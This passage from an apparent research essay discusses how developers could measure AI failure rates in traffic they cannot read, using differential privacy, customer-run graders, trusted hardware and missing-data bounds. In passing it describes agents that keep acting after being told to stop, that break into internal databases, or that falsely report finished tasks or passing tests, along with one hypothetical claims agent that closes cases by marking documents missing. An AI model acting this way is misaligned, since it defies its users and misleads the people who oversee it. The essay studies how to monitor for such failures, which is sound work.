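2. A DP version of k-means finds the centres of groups of similar summaries. The software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never releases the assignments.
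3. Urania adds noise to the size of each group and drops small groups. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, the model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common words.
4. A model writes a description of each group from those keywords alone.

The last model never receives the conversations, so an instruction planted in one can't make it repeat someone's medical history. The privacy guarantee holds even if the models never follow instructions to leave out personal details.

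The researchers ran Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and compared the results with those of Simple-Clio, their simplified copy of Clio. Each total ε in the table includes 1 for the group sizes and another 1 for choosing the list of keywords.

| Total ε | Simple-Clio topics that Urania also found | Average similarity to the closest Simple-Clio summary |
|---|---|---|
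| No noise | 91% | 0.76 |
| 17 | 72% | 0.75 |
| 14 | 46% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 27% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.77 |

As noise increases, topics disappear quickly, but the similarity score barely changes and is highest in the worst case. A vague description can resemble many specific ones, so the score poorly measures what the noise removed. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 over the same range. The noisy clustering placed some centres so far from the real data that no conversations were assigned to them.

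An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to Simple-Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but its average score for each was below 1.4 out of 5. Some of Urania's descriptions were clearly worse. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio's label for the conversation was about Russian language support, while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". That label would not help a developer looking for failures in Russian.

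Even the strongest setting, which the researchers call "high privacy", is weak by the usual standard, since e⁵ is about 148. Actual attacks may achieve less than the formula allows. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases they extracted were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. At an ε of 50, the range was 58% to 100%.

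*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a later method from Google researchers, avoids the noisy clustering. A model freely chooses keywords for each conversation, and the method keeps those that pass a DP threshold. Another prompt turns the surviving keywords into topics. The model sorts the conversations into these topics, then repeats the process within each one. With a small ε, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader. If none survive, the model proposes topics from general knowledge. A topic can therefore appear even if nobody discussed it, so the evaluator also needs to check its noisy count.

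In tests on six collections of short texts, with ε values from 0.1 to 10, Calliope's topic descriptions matched their contents better than Urania's did, even though Urania had twice the total ε at each setting. Calliope cost about $175 per million texts, compared with $40 for Urania. None of the six collections contained chatbot conversations. Cohen and colleagues leave open how well Calliope works when it protects all of a user's texts together, and how to update the topics continually without exhausting the privacy budget. Both problems matter for deployment logs.

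The most relevant use of Urania for failure rates so far is a study of how people use Google's image models. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations without reading a prompt or viewing an image. A model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to remove an object, and the researchers published the share of "yes" answers for different types of use. The same method could measure how often the image model falsely claimed to have finished an edit.

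The published statistics together had an ε of at most 0.04, with a single conversation as the unit of protection. Random sampling probably helped, because if each conversation has a 2.4% chance of entering the sample, and an attacker doesn't know which ones did, noise that gives an ε of 1 within the sample gives about 0.04 overall. The study measured common features, some present in most conversations, but Tucker-Ray and colleagues say that noise still prevented precise comparisons of the length and wording of prompts.

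Rare failures would be harder to measure. A failure that happened 5 times per 100,000 conversations would appear about 105 times in the sample. If Google used the whole privacy budget of 0.04 on that one count, without any extra privacy from sampling, the noise would have a standard deviation of 35. The result would distinguish a serious problem from a negligible one, but it would probably miss a drop of a quarter in the failure rate.

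### Artificial conversations with a privacy guarantee

Counts can't be replayed with a new model. A developer could instead use differential privacy to train a text generator on conversations its evaluators aren't allowed to see, then replay the artificial conversations the generator produces. If these caused failures as often as real ones, the developer could run a deployment simulation for the customers whose text is off limits. It would still need permission to train on their conversations.

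The main obstacle is that DP limits how much the generator can learn from any few conversations, and rare failures may depend on details that appear in only a few. *ContinuousBench* (2026) measures how much factual knowledge another model can learn from artificial text, which can lose the facts in real text even when it resembles that text overall. Models learned a substantial amount from ordinary generators' text but much less from DP generators' text, even at an ε of 100, and less still at 10.

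*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem with artificial Reddit posts, which were of little use for analysis when the generator was trained with DP. In one comparison, the paper's own method kept the details that a parent had twins, a child with autism and a month of unpaid bills. Together, these details could identify a family, and that comparison used an infinite ε, which means no DP guarantee.

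The closest evidence for conversations comes from *DP-RFT* (2026), which generated artificial chats modelled on WildChat. These chats were closer to the real ones in their words and turn lengths than chats from an earlier method, Aug-PE, but Aug-PE better reproduced the usual pattern of short questions and long replies. Neither comparison shows whether the artificial chats would make a model fail as often as real ones.

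A developer could test whether artificial chats produce the same failure rates as real ones by replaying real and artificial versions of a month's chats that it is allowed to analyse, then comparing the rates for each kind of failure. Until someone does this, artificial chats are more useful for writing realistic test prompts than for estimating a rate. For example, they could show a tester how insurance customers phrase their questions, while differentially private counts could provide those questions' share of traffic.

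## Automated checks on logs the customer holds

Even a differentially private count requires software to read the conversations, and under zero data retention (ZDR) the developer stores none. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that checks past conversations automatically while the customer keeps control of the text. Both look for attackers and runaway agents. An evaluator who wants a failure rate would have to derive it from the systems' alerts or persuade customers to run a different check on the same logs.

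### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already screens each ZDR request separately. Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August, extends the screening to groups of related requests. The customer stores the text on its own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it. OpenAI's staff see the text only if the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal a decision or support an investigation.

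OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but the paper doesn't appear to be public yet. Software must normally decrypt text to search it for patterns, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain where the decryption happens or who can change the software. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that without the paper, nobody outside OpenAI can check that it traces these patterns without reading the text. The article names Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks the design is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verification.

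### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September, Anthropic announced an alternative to the 30-day retention rule it introduced in June. Customers can keep their prompts and responses in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long the window is, so it is hard to judge what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out.

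If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these cases contain no prompts or responses, and that Anthropic doesn't use the stored text to train models or classifiers. The public beta had opened by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

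In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications, though Anthropic may withdraw this offer. On Amazon Bedrock, it runs until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A bank that has used Fable on Bedrock since June could therefore have its text stored by Amazon in July, by nobody in October, and by the bank itself in January. A rise in alerts between October and January might only reflect better monitoring.

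The customer's log may also omit some of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists features outside the arrangement, including code that runs on Anthropic's servers and connections to some outside tools. Data from those features follows Anthropic's ordinary retention rules.

Anthropic's staff can't read the text, and the flags go directly to the customer, but the public descriptions don't make clear whether Anthropic also gets a copy of each case or a monthly total. Under older ZDR contracts, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged text for up to two years. It is unclear whether it may also keep flagged text under the new system. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the checks inside its own cloud, so Anthropic may receive nothing.

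### Why alerts are hard to turn into a failure rate

Most of these alerts concern what users do. Anthropic lists attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials as targets. If the software raises 200 alerts about attempted hacking, the model may have refused to help in 180 of those cases and failed in the other 20. A developer that sees only each alert's category and severity can't tell the refusals from the failures. The listed targets also leave out the common failures in OpenAI's production data, such as fabricating facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

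Alerts about agents are more useful because they can report failures by the model. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop, and Pogorelec describes agents that exploit software flaws to get into internal databases without their users intending it. Much of the work that companies give to agents is probably in hidden traffic, so even a rough count of these failures would be valuable.

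To turn that count into a rate, the developer needs to know how many tasks the software checked. It can count requests, but software that uses an API often resends the whole conversation with every new message, so one task may appear as dozens of requests. Suppose there are 30 alerts in 10 million requests. The rate is 6 per 100,000 tasks if a task averages 20 requests, and 60 per 100,000 if it averages 200. To find the actual rate, someone has to count the tasks in the customer's logs and report the number.

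False alarms are harder to deal with. The customer's staff can find out which alerts were real, but neither company has announced that customers must report their verdicts. The cases customers share will be a biased sample. Suppose OpenAI receives 120 alerts, 60 of them real. Customers share 30 of the 60 false alarms, because they want to appeal, but only 6 of the 60 real cases, because those are embarrassing.

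| | Alerts | Shared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 60 | 6 |
| False alarm | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 36 |

Only a sixth of the shared cases are real. Applying that proportion to all 120 alerts would give an estimate of 20 real cases, a third of the true number. Without assumptions about the 84 cases that customers did not share, OpenAI could conclude only that between 6 and 90 of the alerts were real.

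A small change to the contracts would let the developer pick 50 of the 120 alerts at random and ask the customers to mark each one "real" or "false alarm". If half of the sample were real, the developer could estimate that between about 47 and 73 of the 120 were real, and no text from the logs would leave the customers' systems.

The verdicts wouldn't show failures that the software missed. To estimate how many it misses, a customer could plant sessions with known failures in its log and see how many trigger an alert. If the software caught 45 of 50, its detection rate on such sessions would be between about 78% and 97%. But planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

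### Sending a grader to the data

The two systems suggest a more direct way to measure failures. If customers already let automated software read their stored conversations, they could also let it run a grader that counts failures:

1. The developer writes a grader for a fixed list of failures and gives each customer the same version.
2. The customer runs it on a random sample of its conversations.
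3. The software reports how many conversations it checked in each stratum and how many contained each failure.
4. The developer receives only the total for all customers, with noise added.

Unlike alerts, these checks give the developer both the numerator and the denominator of the failure rate, counted in a unit the developer has chosen. They also work for ordinary failures, such as a coding agent that falsely reports passing tests. The grader can still make mistakes, so customers would need to check a sample of its labels.

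The method depends on pooling results from many customers. If a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, a customer that checks 20,000 conversations will find one on average. Fifty such customers will find an average of 50 in total, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 barely affects that total.

Customers could also run a deployment simulation. A bank could send the openings of last month's conversations to a new model under ZDR, grade the replies and report the totals. For coding agents, the customer has the code and tools that OpenAI's simulator needed to replay staff sessions realistically. Someone would have to pay for the extra model calls, and the developer would have to give customers access to a model before release. A bank that ordered the test on its own traffic would avoid some of the legal difficulty of letting the developer reuse its data.

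### Adding counts without revealing them

A bank may be unwilling to tell a developer how often the bank's customer service tool fails. Secure aggregation lets the developer learn the total number of failures across its customers without seeing any one customer's count. Each pair of customers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. In the example below, three banks do this, and all the arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 999 plus 2 is 1.

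| Bank | Failures | Secret numbers | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +317, +605 | 926 |
| B | 9 | −317, +148 | 840 |
| C | 2 | −605, −148 | 249 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 2,015, which wraps to 15 |

Each number sent looks random by itself, but the secret numbers cancel in the total. If bank C's connection failed before it sent its number, they wouldn't all cancel. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017) solves this by giving each of the other participants part of the information needed to remove a missing participant's secret numbers.

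Anyone who knows the exact total before and after a bank joins can still find that bank's count by subtraction. To prevent this, each bank can add a small share of the noise needed to give the total the intended privacy. With 100 banks, the total might then have noise of 1.4, compared with about 14 if each bank added enough noise to protect its own count.

Secure aggregation also hides mistakes and false reports. If bank B ran an old version of the grader, or reported zero to look good, the developer would see only a plausible total.

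### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's owner can't normally read. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the program, which is called remote attestation. A customer could release its decryption key only to a program whose fingerprint matches that of the grader it approved. The developer could check the same fingerprint to confirm that the total came from the right grader, but it would still have to trust the customer to supply a fair sample of conversations.

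*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) describes a system of this kind that Google has built for AI features on phones. The phone encrypts the data and specifies which processing steps may use it. A key service running in protected hardware releases the decryption key only to those steps, which also run in protected hardware. There, a language model answers a set question about each item, such as what its topic is or whether the user was frustrated. Only differentially private totals leave the hardware, and the code is public so that outsiders can check it.

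Google used the system to study what people record with the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. The same process would count failures if the question were changed from "What is the topic?" to "Does the summary invent something?" Grading business logs would take more work, because a grader may have to read an agent's long session and compare it with the customer's code. No developer appears to have published a failure rate measured this way on business customers' logs.

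OpenAI is exploring similar technology. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the company's Private Stack team, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support safety checks without routine human access to the data. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Any update to a grader changes its fingerprint, so every customer has to decide again whether to trust it.

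The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access could defeat this protection on recent Intel and AMD servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and could even forge a chip's proof of what it was running. A customer that hosted the grader itself could, in principle, fake a good result, while a developer that hosted it could read the text. Both the customer and the developer would be safer if a cloud company ran the machine, provided they trusted that company.

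### New kinds of failure

The main objection to counting failures with a fixed grader is that it finds only the types on its list. A grader written before OpenAI discovered calculator hacking, for example, would have had no category for it.

Adding failures found in visible traffic helps only partly, because some failures will occur only in hidden traffic. For example, an insurer's claims agent might learn to close difficult cases by marking documents as missing. The developer would have little chance of seeing this in consumer chats, because consumers don't ask ChatGPT to process insurance claims in bulk.

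The list could therefore include a general category, such as actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, which OpenAI told its monitor to look for. A grader with that instruction might flag the insurer's agent even though nobody had thought of the trick. The total would show that something was wrong but not what, and the grader would probably raise more false alarms than one with a narrow definition.

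The insurer's own staff could then read some of the flagged cases. If the grader flagged 0.1% of a million conversations, there would be 1,000 cases. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 83 hours, but a random 100 would take only about eight. If the new trick accounted for 5% of the flagged cases, the chance of missing it in the sample would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The insurer could describe the problem to the developer without sending any customer's claim, and the developer could write a grader for that specific problem. This would work only if the insurer was willing to read the logs and admit what it found. A trick too subtle for the general grader to flag would remain hidden.

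If customers keep their logs, a developer can also count a newly discovered failure in past logs. In the earlier example of false claims about tests, the developer could then have sent customers a new grader and found out whether the problem began in June. In Google's design, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the question, so an analyst can ask a new one without redesigning the system, though each additional count uses part of the privacy budget. Customers would still have to approve the new grader, and a bank that deletes its logs after 30 days might take longer than that to decide.

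## Bounding the failure rate of traffic no one can examine

Some customers will refuse to run a developer's grader, and no grader can check text that nobody kept. A developer that wants a failure rate for all its traffic therefore has to assume something about the part no one can examine. Statisticians call this a missing-data problem and have long faced it in surveys that people decline to answer and medical trials that patients leave early.

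Let v be the visible share of turns, r_v the failure rate in visible traffic and r_h the failure rate in hidden traffic. The overall rate is

R = v × r_v + (1 − v) × r_h

The developer can measure r_v from its logs and v by counting requests, but it has no measurement of r_h.

### The assumption that data is missing at random

The usual solution is to assume that the hidden data is missing at random. This means that among turns with the same recorded facts, such as stratum, whether a turn is hidden is unrelated to whether the model failed. Hidden coding turns would then fail as often as visible ones, and the developer could use one rate for both.

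*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which studies HIV prevalence in Malawi, credits the statistician Donald Rubin with first setting out this assumption clearly, in 1976, and calls the assumption untestable. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, also says it cannot be refuted, because only the missing data could contradict it.

The economist Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the assumption is rarely credible unless chance decided which data went missing, as in an ideal randomised experiment. People and companies decide which chats can be examined. Someone asking about a mild rash may leave model improvement on, while someone asking whether a cancer drug is safe with their antidepressant may open a temporary chat. Both questions belong to the professional advice stratum, but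 the second is more sensitive and harder to answer well. A hospital buys zero data retention (ZDR) because its prompts contain patient records, and a model may make more mistakes with long records full of abbreviations than with a short, clear question.

Sensitive traffic could also fail less often. A bank might spend months testing a customer service tool and restrict it to a few routine tasks. A ZDR contract can also cover everything a company sends, including simple requests such as rewording an email. Hidden traffic may therefore be different, but we can't assume it fails more often.

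### Worst-case bounds

Manski's alternative is to begin with no assumption about the missing data. A failure rate can't be below 0% or above 100%, so putting those two values into the formula gives

v × r_v ≤ R ≤ v × r_v + (1 − v)

These limits are called worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds. The distance between them is always 1 − v, the hidden share.

If the 0.16% in the example with four strata describes only visible traffic, and 60% of turns are visible, the failure rate across all traffic is at least 0.6 × 0.16% = 0.096% and at most 0.096% + 40%, or about 40.1%.

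An upper bound of 40.1% is useless for deciding whether to release a model. The statistician William Cochran proposed an early method of this kind with two colleagues in 1954, but by 1977 he thought its results were too large to be useful. Manski defends a wide range as an accurate description of what the data can show, and recommends that researchers add assumptions one at a time so that readers can see how much each narrows the range.

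| Assumption about hidden traffic | Hidden failure rate | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0.096% to 40.1% |
| Each stratum fails as often as in visible traffic, but the mix is unknown | 0.04% to 2.00% | 0.11% to 0.90% |
| The hidden rate is within a factor of five of the visible rate | 0.032% to 0.80% | 0.11% to 0.42% |
| The hidden rate equals the visible rate | 0.16% | 0.16% |

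At the extremes in the second row, the hidden traffic is either all everyday chat, which fails 0.04% of the time, or all personal crises, which fail 2% of the time. Neither extreme is realistic, so a developer that knows even roughly what its customers do can narrow this range.

The factor of five is a judgement. In the example, agentic coding fails 0.8% of the time, five times the visible average, so the factor allows for hidden traffic made up entirely of coding agents, provided that they fail no more often than visible ones. Evidence from real coding sessions suggests that this may be too optimistic. In Transluce's comparison, severe overselling was about 18 times as common in donated sessions as in sessions from its own staff. With a factor of 18, the overall range would be 0.10% to 1.25%.

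Manski calls this tradeoff the Law of Decreasing Credibility, because conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The last row gives the most precise answer, but it is also the least credible because it relies on the strongest assumptions.

The extreme upper bound is easy to rule out for some failures. If a model insulted every customer whose traffic is hidden, they would complain or leave. This argument doesn't work for failures that customers may not notice, such as a false report that code passed its tests.

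### Why more visible logs don't help

Collecting more visible turns makes the estimate of r_v more precise but provides no information about r_h. With 10,000 visible turns, the visible rate of 0.16% has a margin of error of about 0.08 percentage points, so the overall range under the factor-of-five assumption is about 0.06% to 0.62%. The range narrows to 0.11% to 0.42% with ten million turns and stays there with a billion. Without the assumption, the range is 40 percentage points wide in all three cases.

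Molinari points out that reducing the amount of missing data can solve this kind of problem, but enlarging the sample doesn't. If the developer raised the visible share from 60% to 80% by persuading more customers to allow access, the no-assumption range would be half as wide, even if the developer analysed no more turns.

Conversation counts in safety reports can therefore be misleading. If a sample of 1.3 million chats and a sample of 100,000 both come from the same consenting users, the larger one is no more informative about everyone else. Williams and colleagues say that their forecasts should be read as conditional on the traffic they sampled, and that privacy changes could alter which data is available.

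### How bad hidden traffic would have to be

A developer can also work backwards from the claim it wants to make. Suppose it wants to claim at most 1 failure per 100,000 turns overall, and visible traffic shows 0.5. With 60% of turns visible, the claim is true only if

r_h ≤ (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 1.75 per 100,000

The claim therefore fails if the failure rate of hidden traffic is more than 3.5 times that of visible traffic. This is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion changes. The result depends heavily on the share of traffic that is visible.

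| Visible share of turns | Hidden rate must not exceed, per 100,000 | As a multiple of the visible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5 | 11 |
| 60% | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 1.21 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 2.1 |

The developer also has to allow for chance in the visible rate. If the rate of 0.5 per 100,000 turns came from five failures in a million turns, its 95% upper limit is about 1.05, and the developer can allow a rate of at most 0.92 in hidden traffic. With 50 failures in ten million turns, the upper limit falls to 0.63 and the allowable hidden rate rises to 1.55. More visible data at the same failure rate would raise the allowable hidden rate further, but never above 1.75.

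With this calculation, readers who don't know the failure rate in insurers' traffic can still judge whether it could plausibly be 3.5 times the rate in consumer chats. But the calculation requires the visible share of traffic, which developers don't publish.

### What medical records show about consent

Medical researchers can sometimes see the records of people who didn't consent, so they have been able to measure how much requiring consent distorts results. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, studied 2,202 men having a first prostate biopsy at a veterans' hospital in North Carolina. An ethics board allowed the researchers to review everyone's records without written consent. The men were also asked to join a separate study that required written consent, a blood sample and questionnaires, and 56% agreed.

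The biopsies found cancer in 58% of the men who consented and 69% of those who didn't, or 63% of the whole group. Assuming that the results of the men who didn't consent were missing at random would have given an estimate of 58%, five points too low. The worst-case bounds would have been 33% and 76%, which contain the true rate but are too far apart to be very informative.

Zheng and colleagues report that the gap widened after they adjusted for age, race, year, prostate size and two standard tests, with the odds of cancer among consenters falling from 0.61 to 0.41 times those among the others. That widening is doubtful, because when they analysed Black and non-Black men separately, the adjusted figures were 0.78 and 0.53, and a figure for everyone should normally fall between the two. The gap among Black men was also no longer statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that a gap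 remained after adjustment, at least among non-Black men. A developer that reweights visible chats by topic and length could be left with a similar gap.

Rare outcomes can differ by larger factors. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna et al., 2023) describes a New Zealand breast cancer registry in which the cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13% of patients without consent, more than four times the 3% among those with it. Some patients without consent may never have been offered the form, perhaps because they were too ill. But only about 10% of patients lacked consent, so the overall rate was about 4%, close to the 3% among patients who consented.

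The way people are asked for consent also affects who is included. De Man and colleagues found only one experiment that directly compared opt-in and opt-out consent. In it, Australian researchers randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to one of the two methods for linking their children's health records. With opt-in, 21% of the mothers were included, and they tended to be older, better educated and richer than the rest. With opt-out, almost 96% were included, and the researchers found no significant differences in age, education or income.

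People who consent to research are often healthier than those who don't, but not always. *REPRESENT*, a study of more than 40,000 Swiss hospital patients, found more cancer and chronic heart disease among those who consented, but less dementia and drug abuse. A hospital that used only consenting patients' records would overestimate the rates of some illnesses and underestimate others.

The medical ratios don't transfer to chatbots, because a patient has cancer whether or not anyone reads the record, while a model's failure depends on both the request and the model. Two of the lessons seem to transfer, though. The direction of the bias can differ from one kind of failure to another, so a developer shouldn't apply a single correction to all of them. Bias also does less damage when few people are missing from the data, so an opt-out switch that few consumers use is less worrying than contracts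 that hide the traffic of entire industries.

### Who withholds chats from AI companies

No published study appears to compare a model's failure rates between people who opted out of data use and people who didn't. The available studies examine who uses privacy controls and who donates chats to researchers.

Many people don't opt out because they don't know they can. Grosse and Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed 906 regular chatbot users in Britain in mid-2024. About 77% were unsure whether they could opt out of having their data used for training, and only 14% knew they could. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), none of the ten participants used the built-in controls until the researchers displayed two of those controls in a panel beside the chat. Eight then explored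 the controls, and five used at least one.

This makes the missing-at-random assumption somewhat more plausible for opt-outs, since people who have never heard of the switch leave it on for sensitive and trivial chats alike. But it also means a redesigned settings page could, within days, change whose chats are visible. The failure rate in visible chats might then fall even though the model hadn't improved.

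Some people remove sensitive conversations by deleting them. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support at least monthly, showing each four of nine privacy controls. Of those shown the option to delete a conversation, 46% said they had used it to remove emotionally sensitive chats, while 14% of those shown the training opt-out said they had used it for such chats. Deletion therefore seems more closely tied to sensitivity than opting out does.

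Studies of people who donate their chats have reached different conclusions. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, donated their chats. Compared with participants who didn't, they were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. Donated chats might therefore overstate emotional reliance on chatbots, the reverse of what we would expect if people mainly hid their most personal chats. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating. Such corrections rely on assumptions about the people whose chats are missing.

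*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) studied people who had shared their ChatGPT histories. It found almost no difference between the 425 who also donated their records from the paid survey site Prolific and the 342 who didn't. Median ChatGPT use was about one conversation every four days in both groups. This is weak evidence that consent bias is small, because the comparison left out people who would never share their chats.

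### Two ways a developer could measure the bias

OpenAI applies an opt-out only to new conversations, so it may still use chats that a person wrote before opting out. It could compare failure rates in those older chats with rates among people who never opted out. This would probably understate the difference between the two groups, since some people opt out just before they start discussing something private. Anthropic stops using old chats after an opt-out, so it couldn't make this comparison unless it had saved the counts beforehand.

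A randomised reminder would give stronger evidence. Suppose a developer shows half its consumers a prominent notice about the opt-out switch.

| | Turns still visible | Failure rate in visible turns | Visible failures as a share of all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 95% | 0.16% | 0.152% |
| Notice | 80% | 0.14% | 0.112% |

Users were randomly assigned to see the notice, so the two groups should have the same overall failure rate. The notice led people to hide an extra 15% of turns, which contained failures equal to 0.040% of all turns. The failure rate in the newly hidden turns was therefore 0.040 / 15 ≈ 0.27%, nearly twice the rate in the turns that stayed visible. This assumes that the notice changed people's settings but not what they wrote or how much they used the chatbot. The result also applies only to people who respond to a notice, not to banks or people who had already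 opted out.

The experiment uses an idea that Manski discusses more generally. If several groups have the same true rate but are missing different data, that rate must lie within every group's worst-case bounds. In Manski's example, the survival rates for three clinicians' patients are between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%.

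### Different assumptions for different kinds of hidden traffic

A single assumption about all hidden traffic has to be loose enough to cover the most doubtful part. The Malawi study narrowed its bounds by separating data according to why it was missing, and varied which types it treated as missing at random. A developer could do the same, because traffic is hidden for different reasons. People choose temporary chats one conversation at a time, probably often because the topic is private. An opt-out covers everything a person writes afterwards, and a ZDR contract may cover a whole company.

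In this example, the hidden 40% of turns consists of opt-outs, temporary chats and business traffic. The developer assumes that opt-outs are missing at random, and that the failure rate is within a factor of ten of the visible rate for temporary chats and within a factor of three for business traffic.

| Traffic | Share of turns | Assumed failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
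| Visible | 60% | 0.16% | 0.096% |
| Model improvement off | 5% | 0.16% | 0.008% |
| Temporary chats | 5% | 0.016% to 1.6% | 0.001% to 0.080% |
| Business | 30% | 0.053% to 0.48% | 0.016% to 0.144% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.12% to 0.33% |

If the developer applied the factor of ten to all hidden traffic, the range would be 0.10% to 0.74%. The assumption about business traffic matters most, because loosening it from a factor of three to a factor of ten would raise the upper limit from 0.33% to 0.66%. That assumption is also hard to defend, because Sheahan and Carroll found that public chats predicted agentic failures particularly badly, and businesses probably use agents more than consumers do. Better evidence about business customers would help this developer more than a perfect study of temporary chats.

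### Paid panels

A developer or an outside researcher could pay people to share conversations that are otherwise hidden. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) did this in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* with 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through a site for paid online work. The participants exported their complete histories, 202,590 conversations in total, and a program on their own computers removed names and other personal details before the upload.

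In about one in five of the 15,555 health conversations, an AI judge rated at least one reply high-risk. When the judge also saw what the user had revealed in earlier chats, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Replaying conversations one at a time would miss these problems, such as advice to fast given to someone who had mentioned an ulcer in an earlier chat. The ratings measure risk rather than harm, and no doctor checked them.

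Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe their participants as a convenience sample of people willing to share their history for money. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) reports that people who trust researchers are more likely to donate data and to complete the process. A panel could still help with opt-outs if researchers asked participants whether they had turned off model improvement, since their exports might include chats the developer can't use. It would miss temporary chats and anything participants had deleted.

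A business panel would have a different bias, because a software company with little confidential data might join for a discount while a hospital might refuse at any price. If ten volunteers accounted for 2% of all turns, the no-assumption range would shrink only from 40 points to 38.

Choosing customers at random would help much more. Suppose all the hidden traffic comes from businesses, and the developer invites a random sample of them, giving larger customers a proportionally higher chance of selection. If customers representing 70% of the sampled traffic agree, the panel can represent 70% of all hidden traffic, because the developer chose whom to invite at random. The share of turns with an unknown failure rate falls from 40% to about 12%. If the panel's failure rate is 0.30% and the refusers' rate is within a factor of five of that, the overall rate is between 0.19% and 0.36%, before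 allowing for sampling error.

The developer could also offer refusers more money and see whether those who then join have a higher failure rate than those who joined earlier. If the rate rises with each increase in the offer, it is probably even higher among the remaining refusers.

### Tests that customers run themselves

A customer that won't share its text might still run a grader and report the totals. That should reduce refusals, but running a grader takes engineers and computing time. Companies with good monitoring are more likely to volunteer, and they may also have fewer failures because they have fixed their prompts and limited what their agents can do. A small firm that set up an agent quickly is probably less likely to report anything.

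Customers may also withhold their results because of what they show. Suppose 100 equally large customers run the test. Half have a failure rate of 0.1% and half have 0.9%, so the average is 0.5%. If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second report their results, the reported average is 0.3%. The developer could avoid this by requiring customers to commit to reporting before they see the result, and by publishing the share of hidden traffic with no report.

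The developer could make the test a contractual condition of ZDR. That would remove most of the selection among customers who stay, but the customers most worried about the test might move to another company or an open-weight model. The developer's figure would then be accurate for its remaining customers but would not count failures that happen elsewhere.

### Billing and tool-use records

Even when the text of conversations is unavailable, billing and usage records may include session lengths, tool calls, reasoning settings and the customer's industry. Statisticians call these auxiliary variables because they are known for both the missing and the observed cases.

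They are most useful for estimating the hidden mix. Suppose the records suggest that hidden traffic is half agentic coding, a quarter everyday chat and a quarter professional advice. If stratum failure rates carry over from visible traffic, the hidden rate is

0.5 × 0.80% + 0.25 × 0.04% + 0.25 × 0.20% = 0.46%

and the overall rate is 0.28%. The range of 0.11% to 0.90% has become a single number, but only because of the assumption about stratum rates. If the hidden rate could be half or twice this estimate, the overall rate would be anywhere from 0.19% to 0.46%.

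Usage records can't show what makes many tasks difficult. A session with 200 tool calls looks the same in them whether the agent is changing a practice script or a live payments database. The prostate study adjusted for much more relevant information, including test results closely related to cancer, and a gap still remained.

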